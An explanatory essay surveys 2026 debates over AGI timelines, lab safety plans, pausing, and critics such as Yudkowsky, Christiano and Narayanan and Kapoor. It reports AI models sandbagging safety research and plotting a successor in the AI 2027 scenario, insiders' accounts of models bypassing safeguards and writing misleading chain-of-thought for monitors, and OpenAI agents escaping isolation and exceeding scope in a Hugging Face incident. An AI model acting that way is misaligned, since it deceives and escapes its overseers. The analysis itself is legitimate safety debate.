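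Shah and colleagues expect AI to help safety and capability research about equally in the near future, because both involve tasks such as running experiments and preparing data. They say it is hard to predict which will benefit more later. Shah and colleagues want each aligned AI system to help align its successor if human researchers eventually become obsolete. That requires a system that really tries to do the job well. Monitoring might stop a misaligned model from causing a disaster, but it would be much harder to tell whether the model was quietly doing poor safety research.

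### Four areas of risk

The plan groups dangers by the kind of defence they need. Biological weapons and cyberattacks can therefore fall into the same group, while loss of control falls into several.

| Area | What goes wrong | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse | A user deliberately gets the AI to cause harm | A hacker uses it against critical infrastructure |
| Misalignment | The AI knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend | It gives convincing answers that it knows are wrong |
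| Mistakes | The AI causes harm without realising it | It overloads a power line because it does not know the line needs maintenance |
| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or AI systems interact harmfully, and fixing any one of them would not have prevented it | People gradually lose influence over society |

"Knowingly" here covers any harmful behaviour that can be explained by something inside the model or its training, even if the model could not put the reason into words. A model that flatters users because human raters rewarded agreement is misaligned, but one that jokes about death to someone at a funeral has made a mistake if nobody told it where the person was.

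The plan concentrates on misuse and misalignment, where the user or the AI acts as an adversary. Ordinary engineering, such as testing and gradual release, already makes severe harm from human mistakes very unlikely, and Shah and colleagues expect it to work about as well for AI. They leave out structural risks, which they don't claim are small, because these often need new norms or institutions that a developer cannot create, and because each may need its own solution.

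To guard against misuse, the company uses the tests and safeguards in its safety framework, then attacks its own defences to see whether they hold. To guard against misalignment, it tries to train a model with the right aims, but also limits the model's access and monitors it constantly, as it would an employee it did not trust. In a 2026 essay on monitoring for the DeepMind Institute, Google DeepMind's new platform for writing about AGI, Shah and his co-author Anca Dragan argue that developers must keep a model's chain of thought readable.

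Leaving out structural risks seriously weakens the plan. Altman and Brockman's fear that people could lose control over even a well-behaved superintelligence falls mostly in that category. Some of what Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) expect in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* may too, since they think AGI may arrive as societies of agents that can do more together than any one model can. A related weakness is that the plan's defences against misuse assume dangerous abilities will appear in models that a few large companies control. If an ability instead came from combining several simple components, an attacker could rebuild any safeguarded component without its safeguards.

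### Hassabis and Legg on when AGI will arrive

Google DeepMind's co-founders have given much more specific dates than the company's paper. In March 2025 Demis Hassabis, then its chief executive, expected AGI in five to ten years (Fortune, 2025), and he gave the same range that December. In May 2026 he suggested 2030 or possibly earlier, and in October he told *The Wall Street Journal* that it would take two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Between December 2025 and October 2026, the far end of his range moved from 2035 to 2029, and the range narrowed from five years to one.

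That is a lot of confidence for a subject with such a poor forecasting record. The 2025 paper cites a review of 95 AI predictions in which the experts contradicted one another and did no better than non-experts. Tom's Guide reports that Hassabis acknowledged using some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AGI more seriously. His dates are therefore partly advocacy, though he may still believe them.

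Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) describes his "Einstein Test", in which a model that knows only what people knew by 1911 has to work out general relativity. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) gives another version, in which a model with knowledge up to 1901 has to make Einstein's discoveries of 1905. In April, Hassabis said that AI still could not learn continuously from experience and had problems with memory and consistent reasoning.

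Shane Legg, Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, has changed his date much less. His median forecast has long been 2028. He distinguishes "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, from full AGI, which could also develop new scientific theories. In December 2025 he gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after it, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with the 50% figure and thought it too early to declare that AGI had arrived, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Inc. Russia later reported that he had raised the figure to 65%, amid a run of AI-assisted results in mathematics and physics that outsiders had only partly checked.

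Hassabis and Legg may disagree more than their dates suggest, because Hassabis's Einstein Test is much closer to Legg's full AGI than to his minimal AGI. If minimal AGI arrived in 2028, the gap Legg described would put full AGI between 2031 and 2034, at least two years after the end of Hassabis's range.

In November, Genewein (2026), a Google DeepMind researcher, took up superintelligence, which the 2025 paper had left for later. *What comes after AGI?* describes four routes to it: larger models, new kinds of AI, better coordination between agents, and recursive self-improvement. *Что будет после AGI* (2026) gives the figures behind his economic argument. Computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5 times a year, and training algorithms have become three to six times more efficient each year. If both trends continued, an intellectual task that needs $1 billion of computing today might cost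 $1,000 in ten years.

The arithmetic is sound, since that fall requires costs to drop about fourfold a year and the two trends together imply at least a 4.5-fold drop. But it is unclear whether either trend can last a decade. Genewein thinks faster and more numerous agents might be enough for some forms of superintelligence, but he does not consider this guaranteed. He also warns that self-improvement can stall without reliable ways to evaluate the results, as Mediafax's *De la inteligența artificială generală la „superinteligență* reports.

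According to Constantin's *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (2026), Legg called Amodei's September proposal to slow down "interesting directionally" and "worth considering", which is well short of a commitment. In 2025 he had told Axios that such a powerful technology "can and should be regulated" (*It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says*, 2025). Hassabis sounded more reluctant in October, when he argued against writing rules before people understand the technology better and said that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". Yet Free Press Journal cites a report that he had also warned of a serious security incident within about two years unless companies and governments raised their safety standards. If AGI is two or three years away, there may not be much time to understand the technology before writing rules for it.

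### Meta's case against a joint slowdown

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejected a coordinated slowdown on 15 September, three days after Amodei's call. He thinks each company has the responsibility and the incentive to develop its models at a safe pace. His reasons are that users will not want agents that ignore their instructions and that companies are liable if their systems cause harm (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). He expects trust and alignment to become the most important differences between models. He says Meta delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking its rivals to wait.

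These incentives are real, but they work best when the harm falls on the customer. An agent that helps its user attack someone else has done exactly what it was told. Liability partly addresses harm to others, though a company could not pay for a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt it. The Muse delay shows that a developer can tolerate a wait of a few months, but it is much weaker evidence that a developer would accept a long one while rivals moved ahead.

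Zuckerberg wants each company to decide when to slow down. He doesn't oppose limits as such, and Meta has its own safety framework, which includes a threshold for cyberattacks. In *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, Forlini (2026) argued in October that Zuckerberg's position had ended any hope of pacing the industry, because a coordinated effort fails if one party refuses to take part. Meta's refusal matters more now that its models are competitive.

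He also argued in an August essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, that people should share the power and benefits of advanced AI widely instead of leaving them to a handful of companies or governments. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he considers a balance of power within the industry essential to safety. Amodei also fears concentrated power but draws a different conclusion, because he thinks wide access to a sufficiently capable model could help small groups cause mass destruction.

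In his most concrete proposal, Zuckerberg says Meta has committed to using most of its computing power to serve people instead of "racing towards recursive self-improvement", and that other developers could do the same. This addresses Anthropic's main fear more directly than his argument about incentives does. But "most" could mean 51%, and the rest of a very large company's computing power might still support a lot of automated research. Outside evaluators might be able to check such a promise if Meta gave them access to its records. Zuckerberg and Amodei both support using more outside evaluators.

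## Critics who expect faster progress and greater danger

Zuckerberg trusts each company to slow down when its own models require it. Other critics think that even the companies calling for a slower pace understate how soon people could lose control of AI, or how likely that is. Many of these critics know the companies well. One sits on OpenAI's board, and others work on the models that worry them.

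### The AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before, published *AI 2027* with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. It is a month-by-month story about OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose models gradually take over its research. *AI 2027* presents the story as one concrete path among many, and Kokotajlo's best guess was already closer to 2028.

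AI 2027 describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that by March 2027 has a model that programs better than its best engineers. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which together do the work of 50,000 top programmers at thirty times human speed. Yet its algorithms improve only about four times as fast as they would without AI, because research also depends on choosing worthwhile experiments and having enough computing power to run them. Chinese spies have stolen the previous model, so the company feels unable to slow down.

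AI 2027 describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that by September 2027 has a new model better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about fifty times human speed, so each copy does roughly a year of thinking every week. Algorithms now improve about fifty times as fast as they would without AI. Computing power is the main limit on progress, and human researchers can barely follow the work.

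OpenBrain starts to lose control at this point, before superintelligence arrives. Training rewarded the model for getting results and for appearing honest, whether or not it was. The staff become suspicious when adding random noise to the model improves its performance on some safety tasks, as if it had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. The model plans to build a successor that will serve the model's own aims.

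A committee of executives and officials must then decide whether to keep using the model. In one ending, it does so because it fears China. By the end of 2027 the model has built a superintelligence, which wins the government's trust, directs a rapid build-up of factories and robots, and in 2030 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other ending, the committee locks the model down, returns to weaker models that reason in readable English, and rebuilds from there. Humans stay in control, though in practice only a very small group of them holds power.

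Events could differ from the story at any of these steps. Better programming may not bring better research judgement, scarce computing power may cancel out most of the extra labour, and a company might catch a deceptive model sooner than in the story. AI 2027 cites competition as the main reason for pessimism about the last point, because it gives OpenBrain's managers a strong motive to explain away the warning signs they see.

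### What its authors forecast now

Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, which forecasts three milestones. An Automated Coder is AI so good at software engineering that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. A Superhuman AI Researcher is AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than the best human experts at virtually everything and could automate all white-collar work.

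Between the start of 2026 and April, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). He had concluded that time horizons were doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He had also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon such a system would need, from three years of human work to one. In August, the group shortened its dates only slightly (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

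The large change came on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming nobody substantially slows development on purpose. Lifland's median had been about 2030. They also put the chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%.

Their biggest reason was a METR report published five days earlier. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in previous years, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and his co-authors take this to mean that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of reaching that speed by November at under 4%. They calculate that AI's contribution is five months ahead of *AI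 2027*, but they compare only one of the scenario's predictions.

They then estimated when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive in several ways:

| Method | Date |
| --- | --- |
| Their full model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7x speedup in November | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in models' research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in speedup per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
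| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods rely on METR's estimate or Anthropic's figures. METR said it would not be surprised if the true overall speedup were anywhere from 1.3x to 3x. With the same 80% share, AI's part would be about 1.2x to 2.4x, and the low end would differ much less from the group's earlier forecasts. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot check the number. OpenAI, using more data, found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a similar measure.

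thezvi, who also expects fast progress, thinks that some people are overreacting and treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility. He adds that they should have moved their dates months earlier, on the strength of what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying. A group whose median shifts by about three years after one report should probably expect to shift it again. The waiting period that Amodei announced on 30 November could also delay the milestone for a reason that the forecasters would welcome.

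### The September paper on an intelligence explosion

The AI Futures Project's dates depend on a feedback loop in AI research. The most prominent group to examine that loop published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) in September. The group's 22 members include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, as well as OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz. The last three signed in a personal capacity, InfoCom reports.

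They define an intelligence explosion as AI compressing years of AI progress into months or less. They concentrate on software because a company can put a better model to work on research almost immediately, while better chips need years of manufacturing and construction. Frontier developers employ thousands of researchers. If models could do expert research at today's running costs, a single developer's computing power could support the equivalent of millions of researchers. Even at the current pace of efficiency gains, that workforce would grow a hundredfold over months or years.

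Chan and colleagues identify four things that could prevent runaway progress. Ideas may get harder to find, experiments may need more computing power or data than is available, some tasks may resist automation, and some processes, such as three-month training runs, take time. They represent the difficulty of finding ideas with a quantity r, which plays the same role as λ/β in Google DeepMind's model and must also exceed 1 for progress to run away. They cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI research would advance ten times faster than today within about a year and a half of full automation.

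The assumption that nothing else would get in the way is a big one, and the authors acknowledge how little they know. Based on limited data, a software-driven explosion seems impossible if the computing power needed for useful experiments grows in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether it does. They have no direct evidence about whether the time training takes would be an obstacle. They conclude that an explosion is consistent with the evidence, and that AI's contribution has not yet reached the level that would set one off but is probably getting close.

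These critics see three dangers. First, the harms of AI could arrive faster than society's defences, especially in biology, where AI may help design both viruses and vaccines but only the virus spreads by itself. Second, people could lose the expertise and opportunities they need to oversee research, and a misaligned model could then corrupt the training of its successors. Third, a small lead in AI could become a decisive one, which might let a company or state escape every check on its power, or tempt a rival to attack first.

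This document is more cautious than *AI 2027*, since it contains no story and gives no probability of an intelligence explosion. It matters partly because Pachocki and Clark, whose companies are trying to automate AI research, signed it and so endorsed the view that governments are not sufficiently prepared for what could follow.

### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, think that slowing down will not be enough. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) depends much less on dates than the forecasts do. The argument runs roughly as follows:

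1. Training does not fix a system's aims. Developers adjust billions of numbers until the system behaves well in training, and they cannot choose or read the aims that produce the behaviour.
2. A superhuman system would therefore end up with aims that nobody intended, and very few such aims would be best served by leaving people alive and in charge.
3. In a conflict with humanity, a superhuman system would win.
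4. Nobody gets a second attempt, because the first serious failure with such a system kills the people who would have learned from it.
5. Anyone who builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods will therefore kill everyone, so the whole world has to stop.

They support the claim about aims with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection "trained" humans to pass on their genes, yet people invented contraception. A taste for sugar led our ancestors to nourishing food, but once people had enough technology, they could satisfy it with calorie-free sweeteners. An AI system's aims might likewise match its developer's wishes in training but differ from them when the system has more options.

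Critics dispute different steps in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. In a September 2025 review, the philosopher William MacAskill rejected the analogy between training and evolution. He argued that developers can watch a model in a huge range of situations, including some designed to tempt it, and can correct particular traits, whereas evolution was not directed toward obedience. He also thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares infer too quickly that an AI with imperfect aims would have catastrophic ones. Amodei's objection that models lack a single coherent goal applies to the same step. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, deny that great intelligence would bring the power to defeat humanity.

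Critics have responded to the claim that nobody gets a second attempt. Clara Collier, reviewing the book for *Asterisk* magazine, objected that the claim relies on a sudden jump in ability that the book barely defends. Google DeepMind in effect makes the same objection by assuming approximate continuity. In a 2022 reply to an earlier version of Yudkowsky's argument, Paul Christiano accepted that one attempt would be critical, but denied that developers could learn nothing from experiments and failures before it.

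Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the critical attempt differs from all earlier experiments because it involves a system that can overpower its developers. In their view, a system has good reason to cooperate with its developers until it gains that ability, and then it loses that reason, even if its abilities grew smoothly.

This answer deserves serious attention because a test of a weak system cannot fully reproduce the moment when a system starts to benefit from disobeying. It doesn't justify near-certainty, though. The July attack on Hugging Face supports both judgments, since OpenAI's agents behaved much as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect, and OpenAI survived and could study what went wrong.

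A reader can also support the policy without accepting the odds. If each of the four premises had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion would still have about a 41% chance of being true, and few people would board an aeroplane with that chance of crashing.

### Christiano's warning

Christiano's forecasts have since become much more urgent. He helped invent the method of training models on human ratings of their answers, and once led alignment research at OpenAI. He recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

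In an interview with Patel on 16 November (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), Christiano, speaking as a private citizen, gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%. That estimate allows for the possibility of a slowdown, and he put the risk significantly higher if developers go ahead at full speed without precautions that would delay them. Over three years he calls the risk "high", according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

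He bases part of his reasoning on mathematics, arguing that AI produced more mathematical advances in October 2026 than in the previous decade. He asks what would happen if machine learning research went the same way, but grants that it is messier and depends more on computing power. That difference matters a great deal, because a computer can often check a proof with little computing power, while testing an idea about training may require thousands of chips.

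He also expects large parts of AI development to become extremely hard for people to follow, so developers will have to rely on AI to check AI. Better scoring of models' work should help for the next few generations of models, but he thinks no current approach has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control.

Christiano wants developers to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes him as saying "they should stop that right now". If China could steal a superintelligence, or the recipe for one, an American company that saw its model going wrong would find it very hard to stop. According to thezvi's summary of the interview, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the pause would last until alignment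 is ready as well.

Mother Jones found that most people who worry about AI takeover still think it is more likely to be a few years away than a few months. The November warnings are not fully independent, because they come from a small community whose members know one another well, and many of them respond to the same METR report. Ajeya Cotra of METR has said that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but she also says the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

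### Doubts inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Some of the missing evidence is inside the companies, and a few people who can see it have talked to reporters. On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believe the companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. She cited more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the internal debates.

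The sources told her that these models are far more powerful than the public ones and are hard, perhaps impossible, to contain in internal tests. They said containment is hard because more capable models get better at cheating in reinforcement learning, including by bypassing their safeguards, and because the most advanced models have hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" in the chain of thought that monitors read. Some insiders think researchers can fix these problems, while others think the companies should stop training new models. Several employees also said that executives no longer appreciated how serious the risks are.

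Two dozen people can't show what most employees think, and worried people have more reason to call a reporter. Some of the sources may not be employees, since Mills also spoke to people outside the companies. Still, OpenAI's decisions in September to pause training and shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra make the basic claim believable. OpenAI told her it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it may hold back even when this is costly, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

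### Danger before release

The companies and outside researchers are also debating whether to restrict future frontier models to internal use. This would keep criminals from using a dangerous model, but it would do little to stop a model from causing harm on its own. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

Critics have complained for some time that safety rules focus too much on release. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) pointed out that the American and British government institutes tested models only before companies released them, and could not track the models companies used in their own research. A model used internally could do a lot of harm before release by planting flaws in its successor's training data, falsifying the results of safety experiments, or using the company's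 computers for unauthorised research. If it greatly speeds up research, the government may learn about a dangerous ability only when the company is ready to sell the model that has it.

Clymer and colleagues therefore proposed two thresholds based on what AI does inside the company. A developer reaches the first when giving up AI agents would reduce its productivity in software research more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers. By then it should understand every safety-critical detail of how it trains and tests its models, and be able to detect agents that misuse its computers. It reaches the second when agents could gain catastrophic capabilities quickly, for instance within a year, with little human help and less than 100 times the computing power of a frontier training run. By then it should be telling its government promptly about new dangers, and its security should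 withstand the best-resourced attackers. Clymer and colleagues warned that most of these safeguards take more than two years to prepare.

Some of this criticism is now out of date. OpenAI's rules for the Critical level already apply during development, and Anthropic has said it is giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's. But that access depends on company policy, and Anthropic decided what METR could publish about the speed of its research. Chan and colleagues found in September that mandatory reporting rules either cover internal research poorly or do not specify what companies must report. If developers start keeping their best models to themselves, a system that relies on testing before release would examine the strongest models least.

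### Halting or slowing down

These critics all want less speed, but they disagree about what should stop and for how long.

| Who | What they want | For how long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | A worldwide ban on building superintelligence | Indefinitely, with no date for restarting |
| Christiano | A pause in frontier developers' work on algorithms | Until security and alignment are good enough |
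| Lifland and colleagues | An industry-wide pause, or at least a much slower pace | Until an international agreement takes over |
| Chan and colleagues | Government powers to inspect, limit and if necessary interrupt automated research | As the evidence requires |

Yudkowsky and Soares would put any collection of more than eight of the best chips of 2024 under international monitoring, and would have countries use force as a last resort to uphold the ban. Chan and colleagues suggest limits on how much capabilities may grow in a given period, and ways to verify compliance with a future agreement between countries. They also worry about the powers they recommend, because a government could use badly designed rules to hold back every company except a favoured one.

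The choice depends largely on what developers could learn in the extra time. If work on today's models teaches them how to control much stronger ones, a slower pace improves safety, though each year of delay also postpones medical and scientific benefits. But if the lessons stop applying once a system can overpower the people testing it, slowing down only postpones the disaster. Christiano's pause is a compromise between these views because it sets conditions for starting again. Somebody would have to judge whether developers had met those conditions, and he doubts that their current risk assessment is good enough to detect when things start to go wrong.

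## Critics who expect slower progress and ordinary risks

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny that great intelligence would give AI the power to defeat humanity. They also think the debate over pausing AI development puts too much weight on what happens inside a few laboratories. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that AI changes the world when people build it into products and reorganise their work around those products, which takes decades however fast the models improve. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean minor.

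### From invention to adoption

"AI progress" covers several activities that run at different speeds. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model. Application turns the method into a product. Adoption follows when people use the product and change their habits, firms and sometimes laws to suit it. Narayanan uses programming as the example in his slides for the World Bank, also called *AI as Normal Technology*. The language model came first, then code editors built on it, and now individuals use them to make simple apps. Extremely personalised software might come later, once people have adapted further.

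Applying AI is slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software allows more driving and more driving yields better data, but that loop took over two decades because developers couldn't let the cars learn by crashing. Much of the knowledge in an organisation is also unwritten, so a model can't learn it by reading.

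Adoption is also slow. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power had barely shown up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Safety concerns slow adoption further in hospitals and courts. The software company Epic sold hospitals a sepsis prediction tool that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it relied partly on diagnoses doctors had already made.

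Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. The survey is now too old to be good evidence of current use. More recent employment data still fit their view. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement, though young workers in the most exposed jobs had fallen behind.

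The 2026 evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor comes from AI companies themselves. A developer can use a new model in its own research within days, without needing a regulator's approval or having to retrain many customers. If METR's estimate is right and Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, then adoption in that one industry took months. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI might speed up the invention of methods without limit, but say their argument would still hold because hospitals, banks and ministries would adopt the results at their own pace. That seems right about hospitals, but it is less reassuring about scenarios in which the harm starts inside the developer and doesn't depend on adoption elsewhere.

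*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) tells readers not to adopt the pair's view just because GPT-5 disappointed them, since the thesis doesn't depend on weak models. By the same reasoning, a strong model doesn't refute it. The pair even call their worldview "almost tautological", which makes it hard to say what would count against it. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens suspects that the pair's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and objects that a technology can spread gradually and still be unlike any other.

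### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's environment. Modern humans have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but can alter the climate, because they have better knowledge and tools. They therefore think an advanced AI system should be compared with a group of people who also have AI, and that such a group would seldom be at a serious disadvantage. Chess is an exception because it rewards fast calculation, which few real-world tasks do.

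Narayanan and Kapoor describe loss of control as a sequence: growing capability leads to growing power, and that power then escapes human control. Most alignment research accepts the first step and tries to make very powerful systems behave well. They would rather keep capable systems from gaining much power, using methods that engineers already know. An AI agent would get access only to what its task requires. Circuit breakers would stop it when it crossed a safety limit, people could reverse its actions, and simpler, more reliable systems would monitor it. They expect specifying tasks and supervising machines to become a growing part of human work.

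They also expect the market to help, because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to sell. Among self-driving companies, Waymo was cautious and now leads. Cruise moved faster, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber, which had a lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. Regulation also helped, mainly through the threat of losing a licence. No agency licenses frontier models, so the comparison supports regulating developers at least as much as trusting them.

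To make the theory testable, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that much of the remaining error in these tasks comes from chance, so greater intelligence can't remove it. Researchers have tested whether models can persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity, but people often give gladly, so giving is not necessarily against their interests. A model that raised more money than professional fundraisers would therefore be some evidence against the prediction but would not refute it.

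The July attack on Hugging Face was a harder test of the critics' view. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet, communicated through unauthorised channels and exploited flaws in shared infrastructure. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that the risks of AI arise mainly from deployment, but this harm arose during development, from a research model that OpenAI used only internally. The agents also turned capability into power without anyone's permission, by using their hacking skill to expand their limited access.

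Part of the argument still holds, because the models were running with reduced safeguards and engineers know how to find and repair flaws in shared infrastructure. OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope, which is how Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a company to treat a product it can't control. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes its title from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who used "normal accident" for the failures that complex, tightly connected systems eventually produce. Perrow also thought extra safety devices could make such systems harder to understand and so cause more accidents.

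### Resilience as policy

Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, limiting who can build or obtain powerful models is a poor defence. They call this approach nonproliferation and prefer resilience, which means making society better able to withstand harm from any source. They argue that as computing gets cheaper, a government that wanted to keep a capability scarce would need ever more intrusive enforcement. If it succeeded, everyone would depend on a few companies, and one flaw in a widely used model could do damage everywhere at once.

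These critics also doubt that a developer can build a model nobody can misuse. A model that writes a persuasive email usually can't tell whether it will be used for marketing or fraud. An email provider is better placed to stop fraud because it can see the sender's address, the links and whether the same message is being sent to many people. For cyberattacks, resilience means using AI to find and patch flaws sooner. The critics want governments to pay for better evidence and to avoid policies that would do great harm if the fear of superintelligence proved mistaken.

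Slow adoption delays protection against AI as well as its benefits, but it may not delay attackers much. A hospital that needs ten years to adopt a useful diagnostic tool may be just as slow to adopt better network security, while a criminal gang can try a new model without waiting for approval. Resilience is weakest in biology, where Chan and colleagues most fear that harm will outpace defence. Against ordinary fraud and hacking, resilience looks like a sound policy, and it would still be worth having if Narayanan and Kapoor were wrong about superintelligence.

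Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to the same position in 2026. *At a glance*, their own selection of their most important essays, includes a May piece in which they ask whether AI risks require extraordinary government intervention and urge governments not to "skip the hard work of AI governance". In June they argued that AI hasn't replaced software engineers and won't. The list runs to August and includes nothing devoted to the Hugging Face attack. In the August entry, they report from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. The agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results. Two cases are a small sample, but the results match the weakness in research judgement that Anthropic describes in its own models.

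### LeCun's doubt about language models

Narayanan and Kapoor could be right even if the models kept improving quickly, but other sceptics doubt that the models will. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award in computing with Hinton and Bengio and led AI research at Meta for years, thinks language models are the wrong starting point for human-level intelligence.

One of his arguments concerns accumulating errors. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of what it reads next. If every token has an independent chance e of sending the answer off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays on course is

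(1 − e)ⁿ

With e at 0.1%, this probability is about 37% for an answer of 1,000 tokens and below 1% for 5,000 tokens. The mathematics is correct, but the assumption that a model can't recover from an error has held up poorly. Current models check their work, run their code and go back when something fails. Agents that complete software tasks that would take a person many hours produce far more text than the formula implies they could without failing.

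His other argument has held up better. He argues that text leaves out much of the physical world, and that a small child learns from sight and touch that objects fall and cups spill long before reading about it. LeCun wants systems that learn to predict what will happen in the world, ignoring irrelevant detail, and use those predictions to plan. The 2026 results in software and mathematics provide little evidence about this, because both fields consist of symbols. LeCun has since founded a company to build his alternative, so he has a commercial stake in the answer, as Altman and Amodei do.

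Even if he is right, the consequences for risk are unclear, because a language model that can't reach human-level intelligence might still automate enough research to help people find a design that can.

### Reliability and the 50% bar

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, makes the narrower complaint that people misread the evidence. He wrote *Misplaced panic over AI progress* in May 2026, after METR put Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more and people online became alarmed. That estimate is for tasks the model completes half the time. Few employers would accept that failure rate from an engineer, and the time horizons METR measured at 80% success were much shorter.

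A simple model shows how much the bar matters. Suppose an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, and let H be its 50% time horizon. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

P(t) = 2^(−t/H)

Under this model, an agent with a 50% time horizon (H) of 16 hours would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about five hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 14 minutes. METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, which is shorter than the model predicts, so the 99% horizon may also be shorter than 14 minutes.

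The same model also limits what Marcus's objection can establish, because it always puts the 99% horizon at about a seventieth of the 50% horizon, or six doublings behind. If horizons double every four months, agents can do tasks of a given length with 99% reliability two years after they can do them with 50% reliability. That delay is long by the standards of the AI Futures Project's forecasts but short for almost any other kind of planning. Low reliability also matters less where mistakes are easy to spot, as with a program that fails its tests, because an engineer, or just as easily an attacker, can run an agent ten times and keep the version that works.

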